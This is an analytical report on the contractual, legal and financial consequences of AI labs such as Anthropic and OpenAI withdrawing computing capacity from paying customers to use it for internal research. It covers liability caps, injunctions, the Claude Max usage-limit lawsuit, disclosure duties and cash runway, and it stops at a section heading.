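### Ending or suspending the service

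Anthropic's standard terms allow it to end a customer's contract for any reason with 30 days' notice. It gives 60 days' notice before retiring a single model, so a developer who relies on that notice could in principle lose access to every model in half the time. Customers can leave with no waiting period.

Anthropic can suspend service faster than it can end it. One permitted reason for suspension is that serving the customer would cause "a material increase in the cost of providing the Services". If Anthropic moved its cheaper machines to research and replacements cost three times as much, it could argue that the cost of serving customers had risen. The argument looks weak, since Anthropic would have caused the increase itself, but the clause does not expressly exclude it.

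Anthropic may also suspend service if a vendor cuts off something it needs to provide that service. If SpaceX cancelled its agreements, Anthropic could suspend some customers, make reasonable efforts to notify them, and accept no liability for their losses. It might be hard to show which customers depended on SpaceX's machines, because Anthropic treats its computing as one pool, but that would probably help Anthropic more than the customers.

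OpenAI's standard contract is much firmer. OpenAI promises that it "will deliver the Services to Customer for the Services Term", and it has no general right to end the contract early for its own convenience. It can suspend service when the law requires it, when the customer breaks the rules, or in a security emergency, but not simply because it wants to use the chips for research. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, found the promise to deliver still in place in July 2026, though other clauses may have changed since the 2025 version.

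How much the promise protects a customer depends on the term and quantity in the order form. A company with a three-year term could hold OpenAI to the promise for three years, but OpenAI could decline to renew a contract that ends next month. If the order form doesn't fix usage limits, OpenAI could also set them low and still deliver the service for the whole term.

### Promises to spend and promises to supply

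Large customers often promise to spend a minimum amount with a lab, much as the labs do with their own suppliers. Kahn reports that Anthropic has been moving enterprise customers into non-cancellable multi-year deals with fixed minimum spending, in exchange for cheaper tokens. These deals commit the customer to pay, but don't necessarily commit the lab to provide a particular amount of computing.

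Under OpenAI's 2025 contract, for example, a customer could not cancel its minimum spending commitment unless the law or the contract allowed it. If the contract ended early, the whole unpaid amount fell due immediately, unless the customer had ended it "for cause". A company that had promised to spend $12 million but could spend only $8 million because OpenAI had lowered its limits might still owe the other $4 million. To avoid paying, it would probably have to show that OpenAI had seriously breached the contract and failed to fix the breach within 30 days of a written complaint. That would be difficult if the order form set no minimum volume for OpenAI to provide.

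The contract also let customers leave if an update materially reduced what the service could do. They had five business days after OpenAI's notice to say they were leaving, and then had to wait another 30 days. It is unclear whether this counted as leaving for cause. If it did not, a customer could leave and still owe the full minimum.

A company with lawyers and a $12 million budget would probably negotiate better terms, such as a lower minimum if OpenAI could not serve it. OpenAI would also have a strong commercial reason not to bill a large customer for service it had refused to provide.

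Customers who sign long-term deals with Anthropic give up the right to cancel. A balanced deal would require Anthropic to give up its standard right to end the contract on 30 days' notice, but whether it does is not public.

### What $10.8 billion in contracted revenue means

Kahn reports that Anthropic had about $10.8 billion in remaining performance obligations, or contracted revenue it had yet to earn, in June 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026) adds that customers' usage will affect when Anthropic records that revenue.

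The $10.8 billion is small for a company of Anthropic's size. At the pace of its third-quarter sales, Anthropic would earn that much in a little under two months, whereas Google Cloud would need about four and a half years to work through its backlog. Even if the full amount fell due within one year, it would be only 16% of a year's revenue at that pace. Most of Anthropic's income therefore appears to come from customers who have not promised to keep buying, and to whom Anthropic has made few promises about future supply.

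The $10.8 billion obligation can be converted into computing capacity only roughly. If serving customers took between a quarter and a half of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, it cost 14 to 27 cents per dollar of revenue. At that rate, providing $10.8 billion of service would cost $1.5 billion to $3 billion. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, so two to four weeks of its total computing at that level would meet the whole obligation. In practice, Anthropic would spread the work over the life of the contracts.

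This estimate could be too low. Customers with long contracts get discounts, so each dollar they spend buys more tokens than average. US accounting rules let companies leave out contracts that were originally expected to last a year or less, and if Anthropic does so, some customers with reserved capacity would be missing from the total. The number is also six months old, and Anthropic has been trying to sign more long-term deals.

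Nor does the figure include what cloud companies owe their own customers, such as a business that has reserved Claude capacity through Bedrock.

The estimate could also overstate what Anthropic must supply, because a contract can commit a customer to spend $10 million without entitling it to a set number of tokens in any given month. Anthropic could slow such a customer's usage during a three-month withdrawal and let it use the rest of its commitment later. Anthropic would also record the revenue later, but the delay itself might not breach a contract that set no minimum rate of supply.

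## What could customers and regulators do about a deliberate withdrawal?

A customer whose contract promises no minimum volume usually has no claim, even when a lab lowers its limits deliberately. A dispute over Apple's App Store suggests that such a claim would be hard to win. Apple removed a music-streaming app after complaints that it infringed intellectual property, and the developer sued in 2024, claiming that Apple had broken their agreement and the implied covenant of good faith. US courts read this covenant into every contract as a duty not to deprive the other side of what it bargained for. In *Musi Inc. v. Apple Inc* (2026), a federal court in California dismissed both claims. Anthropic's standard terms let it end a contract for any reason on 30 days' notice, so a pay-as-you-go customer would probably have similar trouble.

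Customers have more legal options if they have a firm promise, such as reserved throughput they have bought or a token limit in a signed order form.

### What a court would award

US contract law tries to put the customer in the position it would have been in if the lab had kept its promise. Courts generally award the same amount whether a lab broke the contract by accident or on purpose. The customer has to take reasonable steps to limit its loss, such as switching to another provider. It can recover lost profits only if the lab could have foreseen them and the customer can prove them with reasonable certainty.

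Suppose a company pays $1 million a month for reserved capacity under a one-year contract, and the lab withdraws the capacity after six months. Replacement capacity costs $1.5 million a month, which adds $3 million over the remaining six months. The company also loses $4 million in profit while it adapts its software, so its full loss is $7 million. The table shows what it could recover under different contract terms.

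| Contract term | Most the company could recover |
|---|---|
| No limit on damages | $7 million |
| Liability capped at the $6 million already paid | $6 million |
| No recovery of lost profits | $3 million |
| Service credits only, up to one month's charge | $1 million off later bills |

Business software contracts often cap liability and bar recovery of lost profits. Some also exclude the cost of a replacement, which would leave this company with almost nothing to recover. New York courts routinely enforce limits on liability, according to *When Does Intentional Wrongdoing Render a “Limitation of Liability” Clause Unenforceable?*, an article by the law firm Farrell Fritz.

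### Does it help the customer that the lab did it on purpose?

Many contracts lift the liability cap for "wilful" acts or gross negligence, and some states restrict caps whatever the contract says. Moving chips to research is intentional, but whether that lets a customer escape the cap depends on which state's law governs the contract.

In New York, a customer probably couldn't overcome a contract's liability limits just by showing that the lab withdrew capacity deliberately. The leading case, from 1994, involved a software supplier that found a customer's project more expensive than expected. According to Corporate Counsel Business Journal's *The Public Policy Exception To The Enforceability Of Damage Waiver Clauses*, the supplier demanded more money and withdrew when the customer refused. The contract excluded liability for indirect losses unless the supplier had committed "willful acts",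 among other exceptions. New York's highest court interpreted "willful acts" as "truly culpable, harmful conduct", and held that "merely intentional nonperformance" was not enough. A later New York ruling, *MUFG Union Bank, N.A. v Axos Bank*, took the same approach and applied caps of $5 million and $10 million. A lab that broke its contracts because using the capacity for research was worth more would be acting in its own economic interest, much as the software supplier did.

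California's rule may not help customers much either, although it sounds stricter. In *New England Country Foods, LLC v. VanLaw Food Products, Inc* (2025), a barbecue sauce company accused its manufacturer of secretly copying the sauce to sell to a supermarket chain. The California Supreme Court held that a contract cannot limit damages for wilful injury. Brenner and Raber (2025), in *California Supreme Court Finds Parties Cannot Contract Away Liability for Willful Injury*, describe the rule as covering wilful torts, which are wrongs such as fraud that exist independently of any contract. Companies can still limit their liability for simply breaking a contract. OpenAI and Anthropic generally use California law in their standard contracts, so this rule would apply to many of their customers.

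In California, the cap would not protect a lab that lied to its customers. If it sold a year of reserved capacity while secretly planning to take the chips back in March, customers could sue for fraud. A lab that changed its plans later and told customers promptly would be much safer.

Delaware's courts have interpreted similar words in several ways. The law firm Duane Morris describes definitions of "willful breach" that range from any deliberate act to a malicious one. In the case it discusses, the court chose a middle definition, which requires a company to know that it is breaking the contract. A lab whose lawyers had warned it that a withdrawal would be a breach would probably meet that test. *Delaware Court Defines ‘Willful Conduct’ in Merger Dispute*, published by Today's General Counsel, describes a separate case in which the court required only intentional action for "willful conduct".

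Clauses that make service credits the only remedy are easier to challenge than ordinary liability caps. New York does not let a company contract out of liability for gross negligence (Commercial Division Blog). But that rule does not apply when a sole-remedy clause sets reasonable limits, according to a 2020 decision summarised in *The Sole Remedy Provision in the Representations and Warranties Agreement* (Freeman, 2020). A credit that falls to zero when the service is unavailable for a whole month does not seem reasonable. The customer would still have to show at least gross negligence, which New York courts might not find in a withdrawal for business reasons.

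### Why a lab could not blame a shortage

Most business contracts have a force majeure clause, which excuses a company when something beyond its reasonable control, such as a war or an earthquake, stops it from meeting its obligations. Without one, US law can still excuse a company if an unexpected event makes performance impracticable. A lab that moved chips to its own researchers would have caused the shortage itself, so neither excuse would apply.

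The lab could argue that compute had become far more valuable since it signed the contract. Courts usually reject arguments like this, because a fixed-price contract is meant to protect the buyer when prices rise. In *Maple Farms, Inc. v. City School District* (1974), a New York court held a dairy to its contract to supply milk to schools even though the price of raw milk had risen.

The most detailed US rule on shortages is section 2-615 of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a set of commercial laws that nearly every state has adopted. The text in New York State Senate's *Excuse by Failure of Presupposed Conditions* sets out what happens when an event that neither side expected makes it impracticable to deliver:

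- If the seller can still deliver part of what it promised, it must divide its production among customers in a "fair and reasonable" way.
- It may set some aside for regular customers without contracts and for its "own requirements for further manufacture".
- It must tell each buyer promptly about the delay and how much to expect.

Section 2-615 covers goods. Renting out computing or answering requests is normally a service, so a court would apply the section to a lab at most by analogy. The general law of impracticability covers services but lacks the section's detailed rule for dividing the remaining supply among customers.

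The analogy would matter most if a supplier took chips from the lab. Suppose SpaceX cancelled its agreements and Anthropic lost a fifth of its capacity. Anthropic would not have chosen that shortage, but it might still have no excuse. Under the official comments reproduced in D.C. Council's *§ 28:2-615*, the excuse is unavailable when the parties could see the risk clearly enough to treat it as part of the bargain. Anthropic has warned investors that suppliers could take capacity back, so it would struggle to call such a loss unexpected. But a contract's force majeure clause might expressly cover a supplier's failure.

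If Anthropic did have an excuse, it would still have to share the remaining capacity fairly. Keeping the researchers' share intact while cutting customers with reserved capacity would be hard to defend. Anthropic could argue that research was one of its "own requirements for further manufacture", since research produces its next models. But that wording seems to cover material a seller needs to make its existing products, and under the comments, contract customers should come first in cases of doubt when prices have risen.

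A seller is also in a weaker position if it promised more than it could deliver. Quimbee's case summary *Cliffstar Corp. v. Riverbend Products, Inc* describes a tomato paste producer that rationed customers after a poor harvest. The two sides disputed whether the producer had sold more paste than it could have delivered even without the poor harvest. A lab that had sold more reserved throughput than its fleet could supply would face the same question.

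A government order can also excuse a seller. If a government ordered a lab to use its chips for a national research project, the order would probably excuse the lab, unless the lab had helped bring it about.

### Could a court order the lab to keep serving?

A customer would often prefer the capacity to monetary compensation. US courts order a company to perform its contract only when money would be an inadequate remedy, and they are especially reluctant to do so for services, because a judge may have to supervise the work. Reserved throughput would be easier to supervise than most services, because a judge could order the lab to supply a specific amount, such as a million tokens a minute, and the customer could check its logs to see whether the lab had complied.

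The customer would find it harder to prove that money was not enough. If it could buy a similar model from another lab, even at twice the price, a court would probably tell it to do so and claim the difference. Its case would be stronger if nobody had capacity to sell. During the 1970s oil crisis, Gulf Oil threatened to cut off Eastern Air Lines' jet fuel unless the airline paid more. In 1975 a federal court in Florida held that rising oil prices did not excuse Gulf, and ordered it to keep supplying fuel under the contract. A hospital that relied on a model every day and had no substitute might make a similar argument.

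Speed is the bigger problem. A court can issue an emergency order, called a temporary restraining order, within days, but it normally lasts only a couple of weeks. Keeping the service running during the lawsuit would require a preliminary injunction. The customer would have to show, among other things, that it was likely to win and would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, meaning harm that money could not repair.

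Music publishers failed to show such harm when they sought an injunction against Anthropic in a copyright case. They had no evidence of lost deals or worse licensing terms, according to a summary by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025). The ruling came about 17 months after they first sued, partly because the case had moved from Tennessee to California. A customer facing a shutdown would get a faster hearing, but even a month is a long time when the lab's engineers can reassign machines as soon as those machines finish their current requests.

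A typical business customer with reserved capacity has perhaps a 5% chance of getting a US court to restore it within a month of a withdrawal. The chance would be considerably higher for a hospital or another customer with no substitute and a clear contractual right to the capacity.

### Is it acceptable to break a contract and pay?

If courts mostly award money, a lab can take its chips back and pay damages. Some economists and legal scholars think this is often a good outcome. According to the theory of efficient breach, a company should break a contract if it gains more than the other side loses, as long as it pays full compensation. The customer is then no worse off, and the chips go to a more valuable use.

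In the earlier example, the company loses $7 million when the lab withdraws its reserved capacity, and the lab gives up $6 million in fees for the remaining six months. Together they lose $13 million. If the research is worth $15 million to the lab, it can pay the full $7 million in damages and still gain $2 million.

The argument fails if the contract limits damages. Suppose the research is worth only $10 million, and the company can recover $3 million because its contract excludes lost profits. The lab gains $1 million after damages and lost fees, while the company is $4 million worse off. Together they lose $3 million, but the lab still has a reason to withdraw the capacity.

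Even without a cap, damages tend not to cover the customer's full loss. In the US, each side normally pays its own lawyers, and a young company may be unable to prove the profits it would have made. The company's own users may also lose a service they rely on, and they may have no contract with the lab to claim under.

The legal scholar Daniel Friedmann argued in 1989 that a party with a better use for what it has promised should negotiate a release from the contract. The lab would then have to share its gain with the customer. Defenders of efficient breach reply that negotiation can be slow and expensive. That is plausible when a lab has thousands of customers, but much less convincing when it has a few dozen large customers with reserved capacity, since it could offer them money to give up that capacity for three months.

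The philosopher Seana Shiffrin objects that breaking a promise for profit is wrong even when the other side is compensated. The law professors Daniel Markovits and Alan Schwartz answer that sophisticated companies often agree in advance to accept money instead of what they were promised, and pay a lower price in return. That may well describe a large bank that negotiated its contract with a lab, but it poorly describes a small developer who accepted standard terms online.

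### Banks, government agencies and consumers

Some customers have protection beyond ordinary contract law, but many of the rules that provide it require the customer to prepare for losing the service and do little to make the provider continue it.

| Rule | What the provider must do | What only the customer must do |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Follow the terms in its contract; cooperate with EU overseers if they designate it as critical | Put the required terms in the contract, track its dependence on suppliers and prepare an exit plan |
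| Standard US federal terms for commercial services | Keep performing during a dispute; pay for a failure that has no excuse | Follow the contract's steps before ending it |
| EU Digital Content Directive | Have a valid reason in the contract for changing the service; let the consumer leave after a significant harmful change | End the contract within 30 days |
| California's Consumers Legal Remedies Act | Avoid deceptive advertising | Show that the purchase was for personal use |

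DORA has applied to banks, insurers and other financial companies in the EU since January 2025. If a bank uses an outside technology service for a critical or important function, the contract must set measurable service levels and require the supplier to warn the bank about developments that could seriously affect the service. It must also provide for an adequate transition period, during which the supplier keeps providing the service while the bank moves elsewhere. This is probably the most useful protection any group of customers has against a sudden withdrawal. But it binds the lab only through the contract, and a bank that uses Claude for a less important function may not have it.

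EU authorities directly oversee technology suppliers they designate as critical. Their first list, in November 2025, included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not Anthropic or OpenAI. The overseers can demand information, inspect a supplier and fine it for refusing to cooperate, but they can only recommend changes to how it runs its services. If a supplier ignores their recommendations, national regulators can, as a last resort, make banks stop using it, which would not help a bank that wants its capacity back.

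US federal agencies have stronger contracts than most businesses. The standard terms let an agency end a contract whenever that suits the government, but give the supplier no matching right. The supplier is liable for failing to perform unless the cause was beyond its control and not its fault. Some contracts let the agency extend a service for up to six months at existing rates. An agency can record poor performance, which other agencies consider when they choose suppliers, and the government can bar a company from new contracts if it wilfully fails to perform. These terms bind the company that signed the contract, so an agency that bought Claude or ChatGPT through a reseller would have to pursue the reseller first.

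A refund is the main remedy that consumers who have prepaid can hope for. The EU directive lets them end a contract if a company makes the service more than slightly worse, and recover money for the time they have not used. It can also cover people who pay with personal data, so some users of free services may have a right to end their contracts, though they would have no payment to recover. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission and state authorities can sue companies that mislead consumers. No regulator appears to have taken public action against a lab for cutting usage limits.

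### The lawsuit over Claude's usage limits

Subscribers have sued, however, and the clearest test so far is a proposed class action against Anthropic over its Claude Max subscriptions, which cost $100 or $200 a month. Karl Kahn, a customer in Washington, D.C. (not the journalist Kahn who analysed Anthropic's prospectus), filed the *Kahn v Anthropic PBC Complaint* (2026) on 14 June. He wants refunds for subscribers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic lawsuit says it oversold the usage on its $200 Claude Max*. Another subscriber, Solomon Smith, is now also a plaintiff.

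Anthropic advertised its two Max plans as giving five or 20 times more usage than its cheaper Pro plan. Those multiples apply to each five-hour session, but subscribers also have weekly limits, which Anthropic added after launching Max (Tate, 2026, *Anthropic users are taking the company to court over Max subscription terms*). The plaintiffs calculated that for one model, Claude Sonnet 4, the plans gave only 3.5 and six times Pro's weekly usage. If a court measured their loss in proportion to the missing usage, subscribers paying $100 a month would have overpaid by $30, and those paying $200 by $140.

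Anthropic argued that it "never promised" fixed usage rates, according to Law360's *Anthropic Says It 'Never Promised' Fixed Claude Usage Rates*. On 6 November, Magistrate Judge Alex Tse let part of the case, *Kahn v. Anthropic PBC*, continue. He found that people who pay monthly could plausibly expect five or 20 times as much usage per month. At this stage he had to assume the plaintiffs' factual claims were true, so he has not decided whether Anthropic broke its promise.

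*Anthropic must face Claude Max ad claims, report says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs can pursue claims for breach of contract and negligent misrepresentation. Smith can also pursue a claim under the Consumers Legal Remedies Act. Tse dismissed Kahn's claim under that law because Kahn had not shown in enough detail that he used Claude for personal purposes. Many heavy users of Claude write software for a living, so the personal-use requirement could exclude a lot of them.

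The plaintiffs also argued that it was unfair of Anthropic to lower their limits partway through a month they had already paid for, but Tse dismissed that claim, according to Constantin. Of the claims in the case, this one is the closest to a withdrawal of capacity. The plaintiffs may amend the claims they lost, so the dismissal may not be final. For now, the case suggests that a lab takes a much greater legal risk by advertising a specific amount of usage and delivering less than by lowering a limit it never promised to maintain.

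The first ruling came almost five months after Kahn sued, and it decided only which claims could continue. If Anthropic had begun taking capacity from subscribers on the day he sued, and had done so for three months, it could have finished before the judge ruled.

ChatGPT users have sued Microsoft, claiming that it undermined OpenAI by forcing it to use only Microsoft's cloud. In September 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed their antitrust claim but refused to send the case to private arbitration, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. The case offers little to customers whose lab has chosen to use the chips itself, because it concerns a supplier's alleged control over a lab's computing.

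## How long could a lab pay for its compute without its customers' revenue?

When a lab moves chips from customers to research, it loses sales but still owes its suppliers, because most of its contracts require payment however it uses the machines. It can cover the shortfall from savings for a while, as long as lenders and investors don't make it worse.

Anthropic could afford to lose its customers' revenue better than most labs. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that in the first half of 2026 the company collected $3.93 billion in cash from operations and spent only $482 million on equipment and other long-lived assets. By Mowshowitz's count, it has raised $141 billion in total and still had $131 billion of that in late October.

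### How far Anthropic's savings would go

On 30 September 2026 Anthropic had $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments, and could borrow another $14.8 billion under existing credit lines. Sean compared the total, $146.7 billion, with the $69.8 billion of commitments due in the next 12 months. If Anthropic had no revenue and paid only those commitments, the money would last about 2.1 years. (A later amendment to the prospectus raised the dues to $70.7 billion, which hardly changes the result.)

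This estimate is safer without the $14.8 billion of undrawn credit, because lenders usually attach conditions to such credit and may refuse to lend after a collapse in sales. But it should also include the money Anthropic has raised since September. Before fees, Anthropic received about $91.6 billion from its public share offering in November and $26.0 billion from a private sale of shares to Google, Broadcom, Microsoft, Nvidia and others, according to Anthropic (2026).

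Anthropic also has to pay salaries and other costs. In the third quarter it had revenue of $16.96 billion and an adjusted operating margin of 11%, so its costs were about $15.1 billion. Compute and infrastructure made up $9.9 billion of that, leaving $5.2 billion for everything else, or about $21 billion a year. These costs exclude pay in shares, which uses no cash. Some of the $21 billion, such as the cloud companies' cut of what they sell for Anthropic, would disappear along with the sales.

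The dues will rise too. Anthropic's largest chip lease through Broadcom averages about $25 billion a year, with deliveries starting in 2027. As an illustration, if total dues rose to $105 billion in the second year and stayed there, Anthropic would have paid about $800 billion of its $900.9 billion of commitments by September 2034. That pace seems reasonable for contracts that mostly end in the 2030s.

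| Calculation, with no revenue at all | Funds | Yearly bills | Years the funds last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash, investments and credit against dues | $146.7 billion | $69.8 billion | 2.1 |
| Without the credit | $131.9 billion | $69.8 billion | 1.9 |
| With November's share sales | $249.5 billion | $69.8 billion | 3.6 |
| With salaries and other costs | $249.5 billion | $90.8 billion | 2.7 |
| With dues rising after the first year | $249.5 billion | $90.8 billion, then $126 billion | 2.3 |

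So Anthropic could pay its bills until about January 2029 without selling anything. It could last longer by cancelling its SpaceX agreements, which cost $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, but it would lose perhaps a quarter of its computing capacity. But Tully reports that Anthropic has started buying chips for some sites, so its spending on equipment will probably grow.

### Giving up a quarter or half of revenue

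A partial withdrawal is more realistic. The next table starts from the same $249.5 billion and assumes that Anthropic's revenue would otherwise stay at its third-quarter pace of about $68 billion a year.

| Revenue given up | Revenue left per year | Shortfall in the first year | Years funds last, dues level | Years funds last, dues rising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $67.8 billion | $23.0 billion | 10.9 | 4.9 |
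| A quarter | $50.9 billion | $39.9 billion | 6.3 | 3.8 |
| Half | $33.9 billion | $56.9 billion | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| All | $0 | $90.8 billion | 2.7 | 2.3 |

Even if Anthropic took no capacity back from customers, it would run short of money without growth, because its payments due next year are 77% higher than its annualized third-quarter compute costs. It has signed contracts for a much larger business than it has now. Taking capacity back would therefore cost more than the table suggests if it also stopped the business from growing.

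Taking capacity back from customers for a short time would cost a lab comparatively little. If Anthropic gave up half its revenue for three months, it would lose about $8.5 billion, or 3.4% of its funds. There is perhaps a 1% chance that a shortage of cash alone would force it to return the capacity early.

### Funding that depends on sales or capacity

Anthropic's suppliers have promised it more money, but some of it depends on how well Claude sells. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, though that figure seems to include $10 billion of shares Google has already bought. According to Zinner, Anthropic can request up to $20 billion more until December 2030, but Google can defer money linked to the targets. The $20 billion falls by up to $10 billion if Google used its option to buy shares alongside the public offering, and Google did take part in November's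 private sale.

The targets apply to revenue over the previous 12 months, so a brief withdrawal might not cause Anthropic to miss them. Suppose its sales stayed at $17 billion in the fourth quarter of 2026 and halved to $8.5 billion in the first quarter of 2027. Its 12-month revenue would still rise from about $50 billion to $54 billion, because the weak quarter would replace a smaller one from early 2026. But the targets are secret, and Google may have set them to rise quickly.

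Amazon has offered Anthropic up to $15 billion in steps of $5 billion, which depend on computing capacity milestones. Zinner says Anthropic must meet these milestones, while Cape Fear Advisors says what appears to be the same funding becomes available when Amazon delivers enough compute. Either way, Anthropic could probably still get the money if it kept renting Amazon's machines and used them for research. The offer expires in May 2029, 30 months after Anthropic's listing.

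Amazon also holds $6.2 billion of older, interest-free loans to Anthropic. When they fall due, Amazon can deduct that amount from what it owes Anthropic under their commercial agreements. That would leave Anthropic with less money from Amazon to replace lost sales.

Under Broadcom's $42 billion facility, Anthropic issues notes for its chip rent instead of receiving money. A note carries the 9% rate if issued in normal conditions and 13% if issued during a Breach Period. After three years of quarterly compounding, Anthropic would owe $13.1 billion on $10 billion of rent at 9%, or $14.7 billion at 13%.

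The notes let a lab with weak sales keep its chips for longer, at extra cost, unless a serious default makes the rent due early. If half of Anthropic's $125.2 billion lease came due at once, it would need about $63 billion, nearly as much as a year's payments. According to KSL, Anthropic has also deposited cash in a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit and may have to add more. These terms could do more harm than the lost sales, but Anthropic has enough cash to avoid missing a payment for a long time.

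Trouble financing future chip purchases would come sooner. In October a group of banks and the investment firm Blackstone announced a $63 billion deal to buy chips and lease them to Anthropic. If the chips lose too much value, Broadcom will provide support up to the amount of the senior loans, which have first claim on the equipment, according to Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026). That support does not cover Blackstone's riskier loan, so Blackstone depends more on Anthropic's rent. If a lab withdrew capacity from its customers, lenders in Blackstone's position would probably charge more for the next deal or refuse to take part.

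### What a listed company must tell investors

Anthropic could have kept a withdrawal fairly quiet while it was private. Since 19 November its shares have traded on Nasdaq, whose rules generally require companies to promptly disclose any information likely to affect the share price. Giving up half of its revenue would clearly meet that standard, but giving up 2% might not, so Anthropic could start small without announcing it.

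A lab that moved chips from customers to research would have to tell investors honestly why its sales had slowed. Anthropic already tells investors that customers want more computing than it has. If it moved chips to research and then blamed slow sales on a shortage, investors could argue that it had misled them by not saying that it had contributed to the shortage.

US companies also publish quarterly accounts, usually within about 45 days of the end of the quarter, so the full figures for a withdrawal from January to March might not appear until mid-May. But if a default made a large debt due immediately, Anthropic would normally have to report it within four business days.

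Another accounting rule makes the savings less useful than they look. Managers must warn investors if they have substantial doubt that the company can pay its debts over the following year. A lab with enough money for 2.3 years might have to issue that warning after 1.3 years, unless it had a credible plan to raise more. Lenders and suppliers would react to the warning long before the cash ran out.

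Investors could also sue Anthropic to recover their losses if it had already planned a withdrawal when it sold its shares and left this out of the prospectus. They bought $93.5 billion of shares at $83 each. A fall of 30% below that price would put up to $28 billion at stake, although Anthropic could argue that something else had caused the fall. Anthropic would be much safer if it decided on a withdrawal after the sale.

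### Could shareholders stop it?

Public shareholders could not outvote Anthropic's founders on general shareholder matters. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on those matters, held by a company the seven co-founders control. A separate Long-Term Benefit Trust generally elects and removes a majority of the directors. Its trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic and are supposed to have expertise in areas such as AI safety and national security.

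The trustees could replace directors who approved a reckless withdrawal. Even if the plan looked profitable, they might object because faster AI research would endanger the public or because customers such as hospitals would suffer. But Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which he sees as serving good governance more than safety. A withdrawal that the founders strongly supported would probably go ahead.

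Shareholders could also sue over how the directors balanced profit against Anthropic's duties as a public benefit corporation. Delaware law allows this in a listed company if the shareholders who sue together own at least $2 million of stock, which was about 24,000 shares at the offering price. They would probably lose if the directors had informed themselves, had no conflict of interest and made a choice that a sensible person could approve. Customers cannot bring such a case unless they also own enough shares.

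The shareholders' simplest response is to sell. If the share price halved, Anthropic would have to sell twice as many shares to raise the same amount. Part of its employees' pay would also lose value, and some employees might join a rival. Before the prospectus appeared, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the public benefit structure could make some investors value the company less.

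The research firm Forrester expected the listing to force a choice between funding innovation, perhaps at a loss, and delivering results to investors. Its *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* predicted that Anthropic would favour lower costs for its coding product over new capabilities in the near term. That prediction is plausible for ordinary product decisions, but the founders' votes make it a weak guide to what they would do if they thought a major research advance was close.

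### OpenAI has much less room

OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion, or about $13.5 billion including pay in shares, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026). Anthropic's loss, also including pay in shares, was $567 million. The revenue gap between the two companies is somewhat smaller than it looks, because Anthropic counts its cloud partners' sales as revenue while OpenAI, in some channels, counts only its own share, as 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026) points out.

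Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* that OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027. The 2026 figure is about 80% more than OpenAI had forecast. As a private company, OpenAI does not have to publish its cash balance, so its savings can't be compared directly with Anthropic's. It is still trying to close a $20 billion funding round, and it has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive.

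The 2027 forecast assumes that revenue will triple to $105 billion. If OpenAI gave up a quarter of that revenue and its costs stayed the same, it would use up about $66 billion in cash that year. If it gave up half, it would use up over $92 billion. The new $20 billion would cover six months of the cash use already forecast, less than four months if OpenAI gave up a quarter of its revenue, and about 11 weeks if it gave up half.

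Even the plan without a withdrawal may be too optimistic. In October OpenAI reported annualised revenue of about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier. If its revenue only doubled in 2027, to $70 billion, and its costs stayed as planned, it would need $75 billion of cash even without taking any capacity back from customers.

Estimates of what OpenAI owes are less precise. Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026) puts its computing commitments through 2030 at $750 billion. Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026) reports that a July presentation to investors put compute at $856 billion, up from a target of about $600 billion in February. The $856 billion figure may include spending that OpenAI has planned but not yet committed to.

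OpenAI therefore depends on new money from investors, who could refuse to provide it if they disliked OpenAI's decision to take capacity back from customers. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that OpenAI has delayed any public listing until 2027. Cutting its sales just before a listing would be especially risky, unless it could persuade investors that the research would soon pay off.

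OpenAI could give researchers the chips that serve its free users without losing many sales straight away. Free users bring in little money apart from advertising, and in August the advertising business was on track to earn $1 billion a year, about 2% of OpenAI's annualised revenue in September. OpenAI would lose some future subscribers, and advertisers would have fewer people to reach.

### Customers who do not come back

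Businesses can move their spending between labs quickly. OpenAI's enterprise revenue doubled from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, helped by new models and lower prices, while Anthropic's growth slowed. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's weaker quarter partly to its models comparing less well with OpenAI's. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, an analyst described Anthropic's revenue as "repeatable but not necessarily contractual".

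Losing a customer for good costs much more than losing three months of its business. In June, the research firm PitchBook (2026) conservatively estimated Anthropic's net revenue retention at 140%. At that rate, a group of customers who spent $100 million in one year would spend $140 million the next, even after some of them left.

If Anthropic gave up a quarter of its revenue for three months, it would lose $4.2 billion in that time. If a third of that business never returned, it would lose another $5.7 billion in the first year afterwards and about $25 billion over the first three years, assuming the missing customers' spending would have grown by 40% a year. The $25 billion is probably too high, because growth that fast may not last and PitchBook made its estimate before Anthropic published detailed accounts.

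Anthropic could also replace some of the lost customers by selling the returned capacity to others, if demand still exceeded its capacity when the withdrawal ended. Its slower third quarter is a reason to doubt that new buyers will always be easy to find.

Meanwhile, a rival would have more money for its own research and data centres. If the whole $5.7 billion a year went to OpenAI, it could cover about 14% of the cash OpenAI expects to use up in 2027, before subtracting the cost of serving the new customers.

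### Would a decisive research gain be worth it?

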